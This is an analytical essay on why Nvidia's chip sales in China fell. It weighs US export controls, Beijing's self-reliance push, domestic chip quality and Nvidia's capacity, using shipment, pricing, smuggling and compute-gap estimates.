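The US and Chinese governments both reduced Nvidia's shipments to China. The US barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there, and from mid-2025 China kept out much of what the US still allowed. Analysts disagree about which government's actions mattered more and whether the outcome serves American interests.

### Four explanations and their predictions

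| Explanation | Shipments | Prices in China | Buyers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls handed the market to Huawei | Nvidia's recover when Washington loosens its rules | High for barred chips, normal for permitted ones | Nvidia whenever it is legal |
| Beijing would have replaced Nvidia anyway | Nvidia's stay low even when Washington loosens its rules | High for any Nvidia chip that Beijing keeps out | Follow official instructions |
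| Domestic chips have become good enough | Domestic chips gain even where Nvidia's are available | Little premium for Nvidia | Domestic by preference |
| Nvidia's capacity goes to customers elsewhere | Nvidia delivers too few even of permitted chips | High for permitted chips, in China and abroad | Large orders that Nvidia can't fill |

### US controls and the $50 billion market

Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the first explanation. In May 2026 he told CNBC that US controls had pushed Chinese AI companies toward domestic suppliers and that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). In December he warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

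Chinese buyers paid 4.7 times the price abroad for servers with barred B300 chips in October 2026, so many would buy Nvidia's best products if they could.

The H200 is harder for him to explain. Washington loosened its rules for the chip in January 2026, but almost none had reached China by the end of June, and Nvidia's total shipments there fell from the previous half-year. Nvidia had also made few sales under its H20 licenses in 2025.

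Huang's $50 billion was his August 2025 estimate of what Nvidia could sell in China that year if it could offer competitive products, not a measure of what Huawei has gained. At $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT, the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 would be worth $11.4 billion, or about $23 billion a year. The real figure is probably lower, because the 950PR uses cheaper memory than the 950DT.

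### Beijing's drive to replace Nvidia

David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues in *AI and the American Dream*, his 2026 testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, that China's push for self-reliance long predates the chip controls. He points out that China also came to lead in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, which the US never restricted in a comparable way. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014. Its third, worth $47 billion, followed in May 2024, according to Mueller in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*.

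The second explanation fits what happened with the H20 and H200 better than Huang's. Demand for Nvidia's workstation cards also rose after Beijing softened its position, although a shortage of computing power probably contributed.

There is little evidence that Beijing could have replaced Nvidia without the controls. It subsidized chipmaking from 2014 to 2022, and Nvidia still had about 85% of China's AI accelerator cards at the end of that period. The controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to want a second supplier, because Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips at any time. This probably made Beijing's policy much easier to carry out.

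Beijing may also have been bargaining. In December 2025, McGuire's paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then offered the much more powerful H200, but Beijing still let in very few. Feith suggests that some officials wanted to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips, while others may have been holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Financial Times reported that regulators wanted most H200s kept outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, which fits the first motive better. Beijing's later approval of workstation cards suggests that it will admit foreign chips when domestic supply falls too far short.

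The Chinese government publicly blamed Washington. In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry called US measures against Huawei's Ascend chips unilateral bullying and warned that anyone who helped enforce them could face legal liability in China. When Trump announced the H200 sales that December, the Foreign Ministry said only that China favored cooperation that benefits both countries. But the Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies, and did not make that goal depend on what the US allowed.

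### Whether domestic chips are good enough

In the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), He Hui of the research firm Omdia said, "China now believes in its own self-sufficiency." The story also reports that analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the food delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* quotes Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang as saying of China's progress, "We're very, very close."

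Chinese companies' willingness to pay extra for Nvidia chips suggests that domestic chips did not win buyers on merit. They bought about a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in a year, even though those cards are slower than Huawei's 910C. Epoch AI also finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. The comparison with Nvidia's H200 makes Huawei's Ascend 950 look better than it is, since the Ascend has about half the H200's 16-bit speed.

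Total unit shipments are weak evidence either way. Domestic suppliers shipped far more chips than a year earlier, but the market grew by only about 5%, and Huawei admitted that it could not meet demand. Its sales therefore show how many chips it could make, but give little indication of how many customers preferred them. State-funded data centers had no choice of supplier.

There is good evidence that domestic chips can handle a lot of inference and some training, so buyers who couldn't get Nvidia's better chips had a useful alternative. This helps explain why Huawei and its domestic rivals could fill the gap so quickly, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia left a gap in the market.

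### Nvidia's limited capacity

The fourth explanation comes mainly from the anonymous sources, cited by Stan, who expected Nvidia to favor its Rubin platform over workstation cards.

Nvidia has a financial reason to do this. A B300 sells for about $40,000 and contains two large dies, so it brings in about $20,000 per die. The RTX Pro 5500 uses one die of nearly the same size and sells to the large Chinese companies for $11,400. The cost of the B300's high-bandwidth memory offsets part of the difference, but the B300 is probably still the better use of scarce silicon.

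Limited capacity cannot explain why Nvidia sold so few data-center chips in China before July 2026. The company took charges for excess H20s and H200s, so it had chips but could not deliver them to Chinese buyers. Capacity may have limited its shipments of workstation and gaming cards. It will matter much more in 2027 if both governments continue to allow the RTX Pro 5500, because Nvidia's shipments to China would then depend largely on how many cards it chose to make.

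### The gap in total computing power

Supporters of the controls judge them mainly by how much more computing power the US has than China. Recent estimates of this lead differ widely because some count all the chips in use and others count one year's production. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

| Source and date | What it compares | Result | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI computing power delivered since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10% | 7 times* |
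| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Shares of computing power | China about 15%, countries other than the US and China 10% | 5 times* |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Computing power available to China, owned or rented | About an eighth of the world total | – |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026 | US installed base and all computing power available to Chinese firms | Forecast for 2027, if Washington makes deals with Beijing | 7 times |
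| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026 | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's | About 25 times |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | US and Huawei production in 2026 | Huawei makes 1–2% of the US amount | 43–111 times* |

This comparison adds Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The first row covers where chips physically ended up, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk and Rhodium Group include.

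America's total is five to seven times China's, but Nvidia's annual output is at least 25 times Huawei's. Other Chinese chipmakers account for a little of the difference between those two ratios. Most of it comes from Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened, rented abroad or obtained illegally.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the power rating of an H100 server, that would be about 1.2 million H100s.

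Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in these statistics is worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips.

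The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so the number of AI chips is uncertain. But the trade now looks considerably larger than the 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips a year. If IDC counted many of these chips, Nvidia's shipments in early 2026 may have had more total computing power than Huawei's.

### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the one part of AI in which the US has a large lead. McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. On this view, the controls succeed if Chinese buyers are left with weaker chips, and Nvidia's market share is the wrong measure. Feith would instead count how many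 customers worldwide use American cloud services, models and applications, which Chinese rivals could challenge if they had better chips.

Critics judge the controls by their effect on the chip industry, where Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year while Nvidia's fell by 44%. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms toward local suppliers. He also argues that controls on computing power can work only if they keep spreading to more of the digital economy. The rules have expanded from fast chips with fast data links in 2022 to rented computing power in 2026. Supporters think the same history shows that Washington was too slow to close loopholes.

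Another $50 billion a year would add only about 11% to Nvidia's revenue, which was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or $463 billion at an annual rate. If production is already at capacity, Nvidia can sell many of the chips it can't sell in China to other customers, which reduces the lost income further.

Critics of the export controls say that keeping China dependent on American chips would give Washington leverage, but American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* replies that business leaders made the same promise decades ago in industries that the US then lost. It argues that China already has the motive to catch up and that selling it chips or chipmaking equipment would provide the means. Supporters of the controls say that a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, but The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites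 DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning, as a sign that scarcity has led Chinese companies to make their models more efficient.

Feith's examples of solar panels and electric vehicles support both his argument and Huang's. They show that China can build a strong industry without foreign controls to spur it. They also show what state support and a big home market can achieve, and Huang fears the same result from a protected market for Huawei. But unlike solar panels, the most advanced chips require lithography machines that China can't yet make or buy.

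Rhodium Group explains that the two camps also have different time horizons. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. If that gives the leading country a decisive advantage, a lead in computing power over the next few years matters more than who sells chips in 2035. Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress, so they worry more about permanently losing customers and developers.

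Leading figures on both sides have an interest in the answer. Huang sells the chips, while Dario Amodei, who opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI labs. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) that ordinary self-interest easily explained Huang's campaign before the Megaspeed scandal. The scandal damaged his credibility, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that controls help Huawei.

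Huang and his opponents have similar goals but disagree about whether selling China older or weaker chips would endanger the American lead or help preserve it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He also wants the world's AI infrastructure built on American technology.

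### Why both sides can cite the 34%

The controls would lower Nvidia's share whether they were working or backfiring. They are meant to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips, so some of the fall is a direct effect. If they also strengthen Huawei, Nvidia's share falls further.

Critics of the controls can therefore point out that Nvidia's share of units fell from about 64% to 34% in a year. Supporters can reply that most of the remaining Nvidia units were probably weak cards, that the chips replacing them were not nearly as good as Nvidia's best, and that the whole Chinese market grew by only 5%. By comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's worldwide output to grow by 31%, from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026, and the new chips are also much more powerful. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing between them requires knowing what would have happened under other rules. That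 depends on three questions that can't be answered from IDC's count.

### How fast Chinese output can grow

Supporters of the controls have underestimated how many chips Huawei can make. In December 2025, McGuire called 800,000 chips a "very aggressive" assumption for Huawei's production that year. The figure was twice the highest public estimates he knew of. IDC later counted 812,000. McGuire's main estimate for 2026 was 1 million, while Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million.

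The errors did not change his main conclusion, because he had also run the calculation with the higher numbers. With 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, Huawei would still produce only 4% to 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI reaches a similar figure and expects about 1% through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

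The range widens toward 2030. Rhodium Group modeled two US policies, each with slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production. In one, Washington makes deals that let Chinese firms rent American computing power through large US cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table gives the US lead in 2030 for each case.

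| US policy | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the US a larger lead in both columns, which supports the case for strict controls. But critics believe strict controls would speed up Chinese production. If they are right, the realistic choice is between strict enforcement with fast production growth and deals with slow production growth, and the US has a fivefold lead in both cases. Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two policies most likely.

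### Whether Nvidia sales would slow Huawei

In the short term, more Nvidia sales would probably have little effect on how many chips Huawei ships. Supply, not demand, limits Huawei's output, so Nvidia's chips would mostly go to buyers who currently go without.

Nvidia's sales in China could still matter over several years. Competition would lower the prices Chinese chip designers can charge, leaving them less profit to spend on new chips. It would also keep more Chinese engineers working with Nvidia's CUDA software, so they would find fewer of the faults in Huawei's. This is the strongest part of Huang's case, but it depends on Beijing letting in enough Nvidia chips to make a difference, and what happened in 2025 and 2026 suggests it won't.

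### How much computing power limits Chinese developers

Chinese developers have often described a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2025 that the company could not add servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders. The same month, Tencent said it would spend less on equipment than planned because it could not get enough AI chips.

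Limited computing power hurts Chinese companies' research most, by one account. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years.

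The high prices that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled servers are better evidence of a chip shortage than companies' own statements. Companies that trail their rivals may find it convenient to blame hardware, and not all of them have consistently reported a shortage. Tencent said in May 2025 that it had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models.

It is less clear how much of the shortage the controls caused. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for companies in China. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. These figures imply that Chinese companies bought about 16% as much computing power as American companies. Without the higher cost, the same spending would have bought about 25% as much.

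By that calculation, lower spending explains more of the gap than the controls do. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which helps explain why they spend less. McGuire argues instead that Chinese cloud companies spend little because they cannot buy enough good chips. Tencent's experience in late 2025 supports his argument, but Alibaba's negative cash flow in 2026 suggests that some companies would soon reach the limit of what they could afford even if the controls ended.
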